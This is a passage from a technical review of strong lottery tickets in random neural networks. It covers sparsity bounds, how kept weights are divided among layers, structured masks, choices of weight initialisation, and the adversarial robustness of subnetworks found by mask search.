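The existence theorem of Pensia and colleagues needs only a slightly oversized random network, but the subnetwork it guarantees is nearly as large as that network. Malach and colleagues guarantee a small subnetwork in an enormous random network. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* fills in the cases between them. It considers subset sums in which the subset must have a fixed size, and finds that the number of random weights needed per target weight is roughly proportional to

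$$\frac{\log_2^2(2ld^2/\eta)}{H_2(\gamma)},\qquad H_2(\gamma)=-\gamma\log_2\gamma-(1-\gamma)\log_2(1-\gamma).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the remaining ratio, $l$ is the depth of the target network, $d$ is its width and $\eta$ is the permitted error. The binary entropy $H_2$ grows with the number of possible masks, so the random network has to be larger when the ratio allows fewer masks. The next table compares the size needed at different ratios with the size needed at 50%, for a fixed target and error.

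| Weights kept | $H_2$ | Size of the random network | Size of the subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12.4 | 0.25 |

Reducing the fraction of weights kept from 50% to 1% makes the subnetwork four times smaller but requires a random network twelve times larger. If the random network cannot grow, keeping a smaller fraction reduces the size of the target network that it can approximate. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches up to a logarithmic factor, so a better proof could not greatly reduce the size of the random network needed for sparse subnetworks in this setting. Like the earlier theorems, it assumes weights from a continuous distribution and does not cover the signed Kaiming constant.

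*Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* addresses a related practical problem.

Removing some weights at random before the search leaves fewer to search over, but it also confines the search to sparse subnetworks, which may not be the best ones. The 2024 paper therefore also locks some random weights permanently into the subnetwork. For example, if a layer has 100 weights, removing 40 and locking in 40 leaves only 20 to search over, and keeping 10 of those means the subnetwork has 50% of the layer's weights. This method improved accuracy for a given search space or model size.

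### Dividing the kept weights among the layers

Keeping the same share of weights in every layer causes problems when the share is small, because layers vary greatly in size. Liu and colleagues give the example of a first layer with 3 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels. It has 1,728 weights, so a ratio of 1% keeps 17, and at least 47 of the 64 output channels receive no input. Adding or removing one weight also changes the layer's output a great deal, which makes edge-popup unstable.

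Choosing a separate ratio for every layer is impractical. Christopherson and colleagues count more than 18 million combinations for a three-layer network with only 950 weights. Liu and colleagues instead use a rule with a single parameter, $p$, between 0 and 1. If layer $i$ has $n_i$ weights, the number it keeps is

$$m_i = C\,n_i^{\,p},$$

where the constant $C$ is the same for every layer and makes the $m_i$ add up to the total number of weights to keep. With $p=1$, every layer keeps the same share. With $p=0$, every layer keeps the same number, except that a layer with fewer weights than this keeps all of them.

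For example, keeping 1% of the weights in a two-layer network with 1,728 weights in one layer and 589,824 in the other leaves about 5,916 weights.

| $p$ | Kept in the small layer | Kept in the large layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 (1%) | 5,898 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 304 (18%) | 5,612 (0.95%) |
| 0.1 | 1,728 (100%) | 4,188 (0.71%) |

For $p=0.5$, the square roots of the layer sizes are about 41.6 and 768, so the small layer gets 41.6/809.6 of the weights kept. For $p=0.1$, the formula would give the small layer 2,119 weights, more than it has, so it keeps all 1,728 and the large layer gets the rest. The difference is small relative to the large layer's size.

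Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about each extreme. The choice $p=1$ approximately maximises the number of possible masks. To see why, move one kept weight from layer $j$ to layer $k$. This multiplies the number of masks by

$$\frac{m_j}{n_j-m_j+1}\cdot\frac{n_k-m_k}{m_k+1}.$$

When the number of masks is at its maximum, no such move in either direction can increase it, so the shares $m_j/n_j$ and $m_k/n_k$ differ by at most $1/n_j+1/n_k$.

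The choice $p=0$ maximises the product $m_1m_2\cdots m_L$, which is an upper bound on the number of paths from input to output. If one layer keeps 4 weights and another keeps 6, keeping 5 in each instead raises the product of the two numbers from 24 to 25. Such changes stop helping once the numbers are equal or the layer with the smaller number already keeps all its weights.

The two aims conflict. Suppose two layers have 10 and 100 weights and the mask keeps 11 in total. Keeping 1 weight in the first layer and 10 in the second allows about $1.7\times10^{14}$ masks but at most 10 paths, while keeping 5 and 6 allows up to 30 paths but only about $3\times10^{11}$ masks. Neither theorem covers robustness, and the bound on paths does not apply directly to a ResNet, whose shortcuts let signals bypass layers. The best value of $p$ therefore has to be found by experiment.

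### The grid of ratios and layer rules

Liu and colleagues tested seven ratios with seven values of $p$ on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-34s with weights of +1 or −1. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the values of $p$, including the best value for each ratio.

| Weights kept | $p=0$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.16% | 4.35% | 9.21% | 28.90% | **42.85%** |
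| 20% | 6.86% | 15.03% | 32.70% | 41.51% | **43.23%** |
| 10% | 23.01% | 28.12% | 42.84% | **43.64%** | 42.13% |
| 5% | 41.61% | 42.65% | 43.62% | **43.88%** | 41.12% |
| 1% | 44.60% | **44.88%** | 42.45% | 39.12% | 34.57% |
| 0.5% | 40.70% | **40.97%** | 40.55% | 33.61% | 26.67% |
| 0.2% | **34.97%** | 33.09% | 30.08% | 28.07% | 20.56% |

With equal shares, the best accuracy is 43.23%, at a ratio of 20%. The best overall is 44.88%, with $p=0.1$ and a ratio of 1%. When $p$ suits the ratio, accuracy stays within about two points between ratios of 50% and 1%, and falls substantially only below 1%. Much of the accuracy loss that seems to come from keeping too few weights therefore comes from dividing them poorly among the layers.

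The failures in the upper left have the opposite cause. The layer sizes of ResNet-34 imply that with $p=0$ and a ratio of 50%, 20 of its 37 weight layers keep every weight and another 11 keep 88%. Most layers therefore stay exactly as they were randomly initialised, although the network loses half its weights. Robust accuracy can fall to 2.16%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the attack also changes predictions that were correct by chance. Keeping 70% of the weights in every layer, as Fu and colleagues did, avoids this.

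When 1% of ResNet-34's weights are kept, $p=0.1$ keeps the whole first layer, about 77% of the last layer and about 0.3% of each of the largest layers. With $p=1$, the last layer would keep 51 of its 5,120 weights, or about five per class.

The position of the peak is less certain. Liu and colleagues note that robust accuracy with equal shares is highest at 20%, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues found the best natural accuracy at 50%. Liu and colleagues connect this difference with earlier work in which adversarial training favoured sparse kernels. But the robust accuracies at 20% and 50% differ by only 0.38 points, and much smaller changes to the method have larger effects. When Liu and colleagues drew the initial scores from a range ten times narrower, the result at a ratio of 1% fell from 34.57% to 30.62% with $p=1$, and from 42.45% to 39.95% with $p=0.5$. With $p=0.1$ it changed little,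 from 44.88% to 45.06%. This supports their argument that equal shares make the search unstable when few weights remain.

The layer rule matters more under attack. In the runs with the narrower range, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered robust accuracy by 14.4 points. In a search on unmodified images, the same change lowered natural accuracy by only 5.0 points, from 93.99% to 89.03%. The rule also matters more when the weights are random. HYDRA, which trains its weights, lost only 2.2 points of robust accuracy, from 42.73% to 40.51%, presumably because training can partly make up for a poor division of weights between layers.

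Liu and colleagues chose $p=0.1$ by its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, which may slightly inflate that result. However, the same value also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 26.32% with equal shares to 34.83%.

Another option is to set one budget for the whole network and let the search divide it among the layers. *Effective Sparsification of Neural Networks with Global Sparsity Constraint* (2021) tested this by keeping 2% of the random weights of a ResNet32 and measuring accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack. Its method, ProbMask, reached about 50% accuracy, while edge-popup stayed below 30%. ProbMask also searches differently, so the budget may not explain the whole gap. Ranking all of edge-popup's scores together is risky because scores can differ in size from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues warn that keeping a very small fraction of the weights may then remove entire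 layers.

### Rows, kernels and channels

So far the mask could remove any individual weight. Scattered zeros do little to speed up a network on ordinary hardware, whereas removing whole channels leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on any hardware. Fu and colleagues therefore compared four mask patterns in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The drawing shows each pattern in a layer with two input and two output channels, where the mask keeps 18 of the 36 weights (#) and removes the others (·).

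```
         element-wise      row-wise         kernel-wise      channel-wise
         in 1    in 2      in 1    in 2     in 1    in 2     in 1    in 2

out 1    # · #   · # ·     # # #   · · ·    # # #   · · ·    # # #   · · ·
         · # ·   # # ·     · · ·   # # #    # # #   · · ·    # # #   · · ·
         # · #   · · #     # # #   · · ·    # # #   · · ·    # # #   · · ·

out 2    · # #   # · ·     · · ·   # # #    · · ·   # # #    # # #   · · ·
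         · · #   · # #     · · ·   # # #    · · ·   # # #    # # #   · · ·
         # · ·   # # ·     # # #   · · ·    · · ·   # # #    # # #   · · ·
```

Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks with the element-wise, row-wise and kernel-wise patterns, although the row-wise and kernel-wise ones fell further behind the adversarially trained network. They found none with decent robustness under the channel-wise pattern. Their explanation is that a whole block of random weights is unlikely to extract useful features by luck.

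We can estimate this roughly with the earlier sign calculation. Suppose a layer has 64 input channels, 128 output channels and random signs, the task requires a particular sign for every weight, and the mask keeps the 20% of blocks with the most correct signs.

| Pattern | Weights per block | Kept weights with the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | 1 | 100% |
| Row-wise | 3 | 88% |
| Kernel-wise | 9 | 73% |
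| Channel-wise | 1,152 | 52% |

A row of three weights has all the right signs one time in eight, so good rows are common. A channel has 1,152 weights, and nearly every channel has the right sign on about half of them, so even the best channels are hardly better than one chosen at random. Fu and colleagues observed the same order, with rows ahead of channels, though a real task does not require a particular sign for every weight.

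### Theory for structured patterns

Removing only whole units remains a problem in a moderately larger network. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied how many hidden units a random two-layer network needs for pruning to approximate a single ReLU unit with $d$ inputs and no bias. If the mask can remove only whole hidden units and the output weights all equal 1, the network needs at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ hidden units, up to a cap that grows exponentially with $d$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the approximation error, not a perturbation limit. The proof also works for output weights of random sign and equal magnitude. If the mask can remove individual weights, about $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ hidden units are enough.

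With 100 inputs, reducing the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the lower bound for removing units by 100, but the number sufficient for removing weights grows by only about two thirds. The difference matters most in deep networks, where errors accumulate, so each layer has to be more accurate.

The proof depends on where the network's output bends. A ReLU unit's output bends where its weighted sum crosses zero, so the target has one bend. Every hidden unit the mask keeps adds a bend at a random place, and the subnetwork can be accurate only if one bend lies very close to the target's and the others cancel out. Removing individual weights avoids this problem because a hidden unit with a single remaining input always bends where that input is zero. Many such units can then add up to the right slope without adding bends elsewhere.

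Malach and colleagues relied on an exponential lower bound for removing whole units, but Ferré and colleagues point out that this bound allowed the target a very large bias, of order $d^4$. Their own lower bound needs no bias, grows only linearly with $1/\varepsilon$, and does not rule out structured subnetworks in a large enough random network.

Da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023) proved in *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* that such subnetworks do exist if the mask combines two patterns. Their random network has two layers for each target layer, and the first of these has 1 by 1 kernels. The first pattern is a fixed block pattern that connects each intermediate channel to only one input channel. The second then removes whole intermediate channels until the remaining ones add up to the target's kernels.

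This is a subset-sum problem in which each random item is a list of numbers instead of a single number. For 3 by 3 kernels and 64 output channels, one subset has to match 576 values at once. Applying the ordinary subset-sum theorem to such lists would take exponentially many of them. The new theorem needs a number proportional to

$$d^5c^5\log^2\frac{d\,c\,c'\,l}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is now the number of weights in a kernel, $c$ and $c'$ are the numbers of output and input channels, and $l$ is the target's depth. In the example, $d^5c^5$ is already about $6\times10^{13}$, so the theorem shows that structured subnetworks exist but says little about networks of practical size. The bound has improved since the first version, which had $d^7c^6$, and da Cunha and colleagues expect that the underlying subset-sum problem needs only an almost linear dependence on dimension.

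Structured patterns do much less harm when some of the weights can learn. *ExplainFix* (2023) fixed the spatial filters of several chest X-ray networks at random values, set the least important filters to zero and trained only the non-spatial weights. With 95% of its spatial filters removed, ResNet50 performed nearly as well as the fully trained network. That experiment involved no attacks, but *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) found robust structured subnetworks in BERT, a pretrained language model. It removed whole attention heads and hidden units, then fine-tuned what was left. On film reviews, a subnetwork with 58 million of 85 million weights had 63.8% accuracy under an attack that replaced words with synonyms, compared with 30.2% for the full model after PGD adversarial training. Since removing large structures can be compatible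 with robustness, channel-wise masks seem to fail in random networks because the weights inside the channels are random.

### Channels that free masks empty by themselves

Liu and colleagues found that their element-wise masks had removed many whole channels, though nothing required them to. In the layers they examined, which had 256 input and 256 output channels and kept 1% of the weights, about 40% of the channels were empty. In two consecutive layers of the same block, the output channels missing from the first were largely the input channels missing from the second.

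Chance cannot explain this. Each channel in such a layer has 2,304 weights, so a random mask would keep about 23 on average and would leave a given channel empty about once in ten billion times. The kept weights also clustered within kernels. A random mask would produce about eight kernels with three kept weights and probably none with four, but the learned masks had many with more than three and a few with all nine.

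This is compatible with the failure of channel-wise masks, because the two kinds of mask treat the surviving channels differently. A channel-wise mask keeps every weight in them. In the layers that Liu and colleagues examined, the other kind of mask emptied 40% of the channels and also removed more than 98% of the weights in the rest. Channel-wise masks therefore fail because they keep channels whole, and dropping channels may itself be harmless. The theorem of da Cunha and colleagues is consistent with this, since whole channels are removed only after a finer pattern has thinned out the connections.

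The search itself may also create empty channels. In edge-popup, the score of an outgoing connection changes in proportion to the channel's output, which is zero if the channel has lost all its inputs. The scores of the incoming connections stop changing if the channel has lost all its outgoing connections. A channel with neither incoming nor outgoing connections therefore receives no further updates from the loss and is likely to stay empty, which would explain the alignment between consecutive layers. Liu and colleagues did not test this inference from the update rule, but it fits their observation that the same structure appears in searches on unmodified images and so is not specific to robust subnetworks.

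A combined search could test whether it matters which channels are removed. The experimenter would remove 40% of the channels inside each block, then search for an element-wise mask in the rest, keeping as many weights in total as an unrestricted search. One version would remove the channels that an earlier search had emptied, and another would remove channels at random. If both matched the unrestricted search under AutoAttack, the network would have had more channels than it needed. If only the first did, the choice of channels would matter too. Either way, deleting a channel with no weights left on either side doesn't change the output, and deleting 40% of the channels between two layers saves 40% of those layers' computation, even on hardware that cannot skip scattered zeros.

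## Choosing the random initial weights

A mask search cannot change the weights, so it can only select from their initial values. The scale of the distribution they are drawn from determines their average size, and its shape determines how much they differ in size. In the experiments, weights of equal size and random sign worked better than weights of varying size. In networks with normalisation layers, the scale has much less effect than one might expect.

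### Five initialisations

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of incoming connections per output unit and $n'$ is the number of outgoing connections per input unit. The last column gives their values for a layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels, where $n$ and $n'$ are both 1,152.

| Initialisation | Weights | Example layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiming normal | normal, standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$ | standard deviation 0.0417 |
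| Signed Kaiming constant | $+\sqrt{2/n}$ or $-\sqrt{2/n}$ | ±0.0417 |
| Kaiming uniform | uniform between $-\sqrt{6/n}$ and $\sqrt{6/n}$ | between −0.0722 and 0.0722 |
| Xavier normal | normal, standard deviation $\sqrt{2/(n+n')}$ | standard deviation 0.0295 |
| Plain binary | +1 or −1 | ±1 |

The three Kaiming versions have the same standard deviation and differ only in the shape of their distributions. Their factor of 2 compensates for ReLU, which sets about half of its inputs to zero. Xavier normal does not make this correction, so its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ when $n$ and $n'$ are equal.

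These formulas assume that the layer uses every connection. If a mask keeps a share $r$ of the weights, dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt r$ keeps the signal at its intended strength. When 1% of the weights remain, this correction raises the constant in the example from 0.0417 to 0.417. Ramanujan and colleagues found that it made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues include it in their definition of the signed Kaiming constant.

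### Tests with frozen weights

Fu and colleagues tested every initialisation in the table except plain binary weights, and found robust subnetworks of ResNet18 with all four on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At equal remaining ratios, the signed Kaiming constant always gave the highest robust accuracy and also gave the highest natural accuracy.

The experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues on ImageNet, which involved no attack, show how large the advantage can be. Keeping 30% of the weights in each case, they compared the signed constant with Kaiming normal:

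| Random network | Weights kept | Kaiming normal | Signed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% |

With signed constants, the ResNet-50 subnetwork beats the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork with normal weights, which is almost three times its size. The advantage depends on the weights staying frozen, as it shrank to 0.1 points when Ramanujan and colleagues then trained the weights of the ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 subnetworks.

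### Why the scale does not change the predicted label

Liu and colleagues argue that the magnitude of the initial weights cannot affect a network's predictions if a batch normalisation layer follows every convolution. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by $\alpha$ multiplies its output $I$, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ by the same factor, which therefore cancels:

$$\frac{\alpha I-\alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma}=\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

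In the example layer, changing the weights from ±1/24 to ±1 makes $\alpha$ equal to 24, but the next layer receives the same values as before. The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the change multiplies the outputs for all classes by the same factor, and the largest output stays the largest.

This argument applies only to multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same factor. Replacing normal weights with signed constants changes their relative sizes, which normalisation cannot undo. Scale cannot explain why signed constants beat Kaiming normal weights, because normalisation cancels it and both have the same standard deviation, so the cause must be the shape of the distribution.

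The scale can still affect the search, because the loss depends on the size of the final outputs. At a remaining ratio of 30%, the correction for that ratio makes the weights about 1.8 times as large. Normalisation cancels this increase in the hidden layers of a ResNet, so the correction probably helped on ImageNet by making the final outputs larger.

The small CIFAR-10 networks of Ramanujan and colleagues have no normalisation layers, and their accuracy fell sharply with Xavier normal or Kaiming uniform weights. If the biases are zero, scaling all of a layer's weights by the same positive factor still doesn't change the predicted label, because ReLU passes the factor on to the next layer. But the factors multiply across layers, so dividing all the weights in the seven-layer Conv4 by $\sqrt2$ makes the final outputs about 11 times smaller. The gradients for the scores shrink by a similar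 factor, so the search moves much more slowly.

The poor result for Kaiming uniform may have the same cause. Ramanujan and colleagues used PyTorch, which by default draws uniform weights from a range 2.4 times narrower than the one in the table. Over seven layers, that would make the outputs more than 500 times smaller. If they used this default, their result is only weak evidence about the uniform shape itself.

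### The exception for pre-activation ResNets

Fu and colleagues use a pre-activation ResNet18, which normalises the input of each convolution instead of its output. Each block adds the unnormalised output of its second convolution to the signal that bypasses the block. The relative scale of the two therefore affects the sum, and later normalisation layers cannot separate them.

Multiplying every layer's weights by the same factor is still harmless, because it enlarges both parts of each sum equally. Changing from Kaiming constants to ±1 is not harmless, because it multiplies the weights of different layers by different factors. The network's first convolution has 27 inputs per output unit, so its weights grow by a factor of 3.7, while the second convolution of the first block has 576, so its weights grow by a factor of 17. That block would then count 4.6 times as much in the first sum as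 before. The argument of Liu and colleagues therefore does not apply to this network, and results for ±1 weights in their ResNet-34 may not either.

### Why equal magnitudes may help

The table shows the earlier sign calculation repeated for three shapes, again with all inputs equally important. It gives the cosine for the best possible mask and suggests one reason why shape matters.

| Weights kept | Equal magnitudes | Uniform | Normal |
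|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

A mask that keeps few weights can be limited to those with the right sign and similar magnitudes, so the shape of the initial distribution hardly matters. If the mask keeps half the weights, it must include nearly every weight with the right sign, even those that are far too small or too large. However, this calculation does not explain why the signed constant also did better at low remaining ratios in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

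The search algorithm may be part of the reason. Edge-popup changes a score in proportion to the size of its weight, so the scores of very small weights hardly move. About 8% of normally distributed weights are smaller in magnitude than a tenth of the standard deviation, and whether the mask keeps them depends largely on their random initial scores. With signed constants, all weights in a layer have the same magnitude, so the same signal moves their scores equally far.

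In *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling*, Gorbett and Whitley (2023) found that in networks with Kaiming normal weights, edge-popup kept weights that were larger on average than those it removed. This fits the explanation above, but large weights may also be more useful.

To give the search better weights to choose from, their own method overwrites the lowest-scoring weights in each layer with copies of the highest-scoring ones every ten epochs. On ImageNet, with signed constants and 30% of a ResNet50's weights kept, this raised natural accuracy from 67.13% to 69.02%. An older method, which draws new random values for some of the removed weights, reached 69.11%. The similar results are unsurprising, because overwriting one signed constant with another can change only its sign. Neither method trained any weights, and these experiments did not include attacks.

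### Large outputs and the last normalisation layer

Larger final outputs change how much the search learns from each image. Suppose a network gives the correct class an output of 1.0 and the only other class 0.5. The softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of 62%. If both outputs grow 16-fold, to 16 and 8, that probability rises to 99.97%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs falls from 0.38 to 0.0003, so the image has almost no influence on the scores.

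If the correct class has the smaller output instead, the gradient rises from 0.62 to nearly 1. Backpropagation through the enlarged last layer then multiplies it by another 16. Liu and colleagues call these two effects vanishing gradients for correctly classified images and exploding gradients for misclassified ones.

They give the factor of 16 as an example of the effect of replacing Kaiming constants with ±1 weights in a last layer with 512 inputs. This is correct only if that layer keeps all its weights, since $\sqrt{512/2}=16$. Their formula for the constant includes the fraction of weights kept, and at 1% the factor is only $\sqrt{512\times0.01/2}=1.6$. However, their preferred layer rule, $p=0.1$, keeps about 77% of the last layer even when the whole network keeps 1%. If the formula uses that layer's fraction, the factor is about 14, which is close to their example.

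To solve the problem, Liu and colleagues add a batch normalisation layer after the last layer. It subtracts each class's mean output and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to the outputs. The gradients passed back to earlier layers therefore don't depend on that factor.

They tested the layer with different ranges for the initial scores, using ±1 weights, $p=0.1$ and a remaining ratio of 1%. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

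| Range of initial scores | ±0.001 | ±0.01 | ±0.1 | ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the last normalisation layer | 33.08% | 39.96% | 41.01% | 31.04% |
| With the last normalisation layer | 45.06% | 44.88% | 44.63% | 44.41% |

The result varies by almost ten points without the layer and by less than one with it. The range of the initial scores matters because the mask depends only on how the scores rank. Making all initial scores ten times smaller affects the ranking in the same way as making the learning rate for the loss gradient ten times larger. A very narrow range lets the first updates reshuffle the mask, while a very wide one may leave the search too little time to change it.

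The normalisation layer must do more than cancel the larger outputs that ±1 weights produce, because it also raised robust accuracy from 39.62% to 45.01% at $p=0.1$ with signed Kaiming constants, which do not enlarge the outputs. It may also help by limiting confidence. If a network always gave the correct class an output of 1 and the nine others 0, normalisation would change these outputs to 3 and −1/3, and the correct class would get a probability of only 76%. Correctly classified images would therefore continue to influence the search.

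The layer does not always help. When Liu and colleagues added it to robust scratch tickets found in ResNet-34 with Fu and colleagues' method, robust accuracy rose from 34.95% to 37.23% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 17.54% to 15.36% on ImageNet100. Full-precision networks with trained weights mostly did not benefit, which Liu and colleagues explain by saying that training already adjusts the size of the outputs.

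### Signed constants against ±1 weights

Liu and colleagues also compared the two binary initialisations directly. All the subnetworks below keep 1% of a ResNet-34 and have the last normalisation layer.

| Layer rule | Signed Kaiming constant | ±1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0$ | 42.83% | 44.65% |
| $p=0.1$ | 45.01% | 45.06% |
| $p=0.2$ | 45.04% | 41.58% |
| $p=0.5$ | 42.64% | 39.95% |
| $p=0.8$ | 41.71% | 38.95% |
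| $p=0.9$ | 40.14% | 35.81% |
| $p=1$ | 39.32% | 30.62% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two initialisations perform comparably. This holds when each uses its best layer rule, but with equal shares in every layer ($p=1$), the signed constant scores 8.7 points higher.

This gap is puzzling, because normalisation should make the two searches identical. If a layer's weights are $\alpha$ times larger, the gradient with respect to its output is $\alpha$ times smaller. Edge-popup multiplies this gradient by the weight, so the factor cancels and the scores receive the same updates. The pixel gradients are also the same, and so are the attacks. With the same signs and initial scores, both searches would find the same mask, apart from the effects of rounding and the small constant that batch normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero.

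The initial scores differed, however. For ±1 weights, Liu and colleagues drew them from ±0.001, the best range at $p=0.1$. For signed constants, they used the setting of Ramanujan and colleagues, whose range depends on the layer and is about ±0.03 for a layer with 1,152 inputs. With ±1 weights and $p=1$, a range of ±0.01 had given 34.57%, so the results improve as the range widens towards the one used for signed constants. The gap therefore probably comes from the initial scores or chance, not the size of the weights.

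The problem seems specific to adversarial searches. Without attacks, the signed constant reached 89.12% natural accuracy at $p=1$ and ±1 weights 89.03%.

±1 weights are useful in practice because convolutions with them need no multiplications. Liu and colleagues calculate that, for a typical block with 1% of its weights, this saves 43% of the operations when the finished network classifies images. A network with signed constants can save as much, because after the search one can replace the constants with ±1 and rescale the normalisation layers' stored means and standard deviations to match. This leaves the predictions unchanged if the network normalises every convolution's output, so one can choose the initialisation that makes the search easiest.

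### How much the random seed matters

A search's starting point has at least two sources of randomness, the weights and the scores. Fu and colleagues averaged three runs with different seeds. Liu and colleagues reported no error bars in their main comparisons, arguing that their results varied little between score initialisations. But the experiment they based this on changed the range of the scores rather than the seed, and only at $p=0.1$ with the last normalisation layer. It does not show how much the results would vary with a new draw of weights, so differences of one or two points between their networks are hard to interpret.

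Gorbett and Whitley isolated the effect of the initial scores by changing only their seed and keeping the weights and the order of the training images fixed. In Conv-6, a network with 2.26 million weights, 15 searches that each kept half the weights reached an average natural accuracy of 89.57% on CIFAR-10, with a spread of 0.2 points. Five searches that kept only 10% averaged 79.73%, with a spread of 0.1 points.

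The masks were about as different from each other as random masks would be. When each mask kept half the weights, two masks agreed on 51% of their entries on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. When each kept 10%, they agreed on 82%, the same as chance. The masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. A random network thus appears to contain many different subnetworks of almost equal accuracy, and the initial scores influence which one the search finds. The experiment did not measure robust accuracy or test new draws of weights.

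Changing the weight seed also changes which adversarial images fool the subnetwork, which matters for testing robustness.

### Signs and magnitudes in trained subnetworks

If a layer's initial weights are signed constants, they all have the same magnitude, so the search for a subnetwork can select weights only by sign and position. This restriction hurts performance more when magnitudes carry more information about the task. Two studies from 2025 examined how much magnitudes matter in subnetworks with trained weights, but they measured only natural accuracy.

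In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) removed 90% of the weights of a ResNet50 on ImageNet with AC/DC, a method that alternates between training all the weights and training only some of them. They then retrained the subnetwork from different initial weights.

| Starting point, with the learned mask | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Learned signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% |
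| Learned magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6% |

The original AC/DC run reached 74.68%, so learned signs recovered all of its accuracy, while learned magnitudes were hardly better than random ones. Two other pruning methods gave similar results, although learned signs helped less with one of them.

Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find a Winning Sign*, found that a pruned network's mask and weight signs are not always enough to recover its accuracy. They combined the mask and signs of a ResNet50 pruned to 27% of its weights with new random magnitudes. After training, this subnetwork reached 73.20% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.11% for the original pruned network. Experiments on CIFAR-100 suggested that the missing information was in the trained parameters of the normalisation layers.

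Oh and colleagues therefore changed the training that produces the mask and signs. On every pass, the network used a random mixture of its current normalisation parameters and their initial values, to keep it from depending on the trained ones. With new random magnitudes, the mask and signs from this network gave 74.65%, about the same as the original network's 74.48%.

How signs change during training is less clear. Gadhikar and colleagues found that about half of the surviving weights ended with a different sign from their initial one, as would be expected if initial and final signs were unrelated. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) reports that most of these weights reach their final sign by the end of the warm-up phase. By contrast, *Sign Lock-In* (2026) describes lasting sign changes as rare, so random initial signs mostly persist. Alternating between pruning and dense training may explain the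 difference.

These studies support signed constants only indirectly, because training started from random magnitudes and could still correct them. The results show that a network can easily relearn its magnitudes, but not that it can do without them. A more direct test would take an adversarially trained subnetwork, keep its mask and signs, and set all the weights in each layer to the same magnitude. It would then re-estimate the normalisation statistics and measure robust accuracy under AutoAttack, without further training. If little robustness were lost, equal magnitudes would not be a serious restriction. A large loss would be harder to interpret, because a search that starts with equal magnitudes can find a mask that suits them.

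## Whether to train the weights as well

An experimenter can also train the weights before or after the mask search. Training them afterwards adds at most a few points of robust accuracy. Adversarial training before the search adds more, at least on CIFAR-10, and makes it possible to remove whole channels. The clear advantage of frozen weights is that a device can use the same random network for several tasks and store only a mask for each.

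Fu and colleagues compared five kinds of subnetwork, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Subnetwork | Weights during the mask search | Weights after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | random | unchanged |
| Fine-tuned | random | adversarially trained from their initial values |
| Redrawn | random | replaced by new random values, then adversarially trained |
| From a naturally trained network | trained on unmodified images | unchanged |
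| From an adversarially trained network | trained on perturbed images | unchanged |

### Training after the search

When the mask kept between 1% and 20% of the weights, fine-tuning them changed the subnetwork's robust accuracy by −0.22 to 3.52 points compared with leaving them frozen. Fine-tuning matters much more when the mask keeps nearly all the weights, because it then means adversarially training almost the whole network.

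Redrawing the weights before training them worked less well. At ratios of 5% to 20%, the resulting subnetworks were only about as robust as the frozen ones, whose weights were never trained, and sometimes less robust. The exception was WideResNet32 at a ratio of 1%, where the redrawn subnetwork was more robust than the frozen one. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the size of WideResNet32, which leaves enough weights to learn useful features even at 1%.

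They conclude that a robust scratch ticket "wins" a better initialisation, much as Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets depended on their starting values. The mask and the initial weights clearly suit each other, but the search guarantees this, because it spends 160 epochs choosing connections for those particular weights. The fine-tuned subnetwork is therefore already robust when its training begins, while the one with redrawn weights presumably starts near chance. If the new weights are also signed constants, redrawing them reverses about half the signs and changes nothing else, which is enough to destroy the match the search produced between signs and connections.

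The experiment therefore does not show that the original weights are a better starting point for training, apart from this head start. One control would be to train the redrawn subnetwork for 160 more epochs, to see whether it catches up. Another would be to train a subnetwork chosen by a random mask that keeps as many weights in each layer as the learned mask. If this subnetwork did as well as the learned mask with redrawn weights, the learned mask would be useful only with the weights it was made for.

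Someone who only wants a robust network has to decide whether the gain of up to 3.5 points is worth another run of adversarial training. The trained network also takes more storage than a frozen one, because the trained value of every weight it keeps must be stored.

### Searching in a trained network

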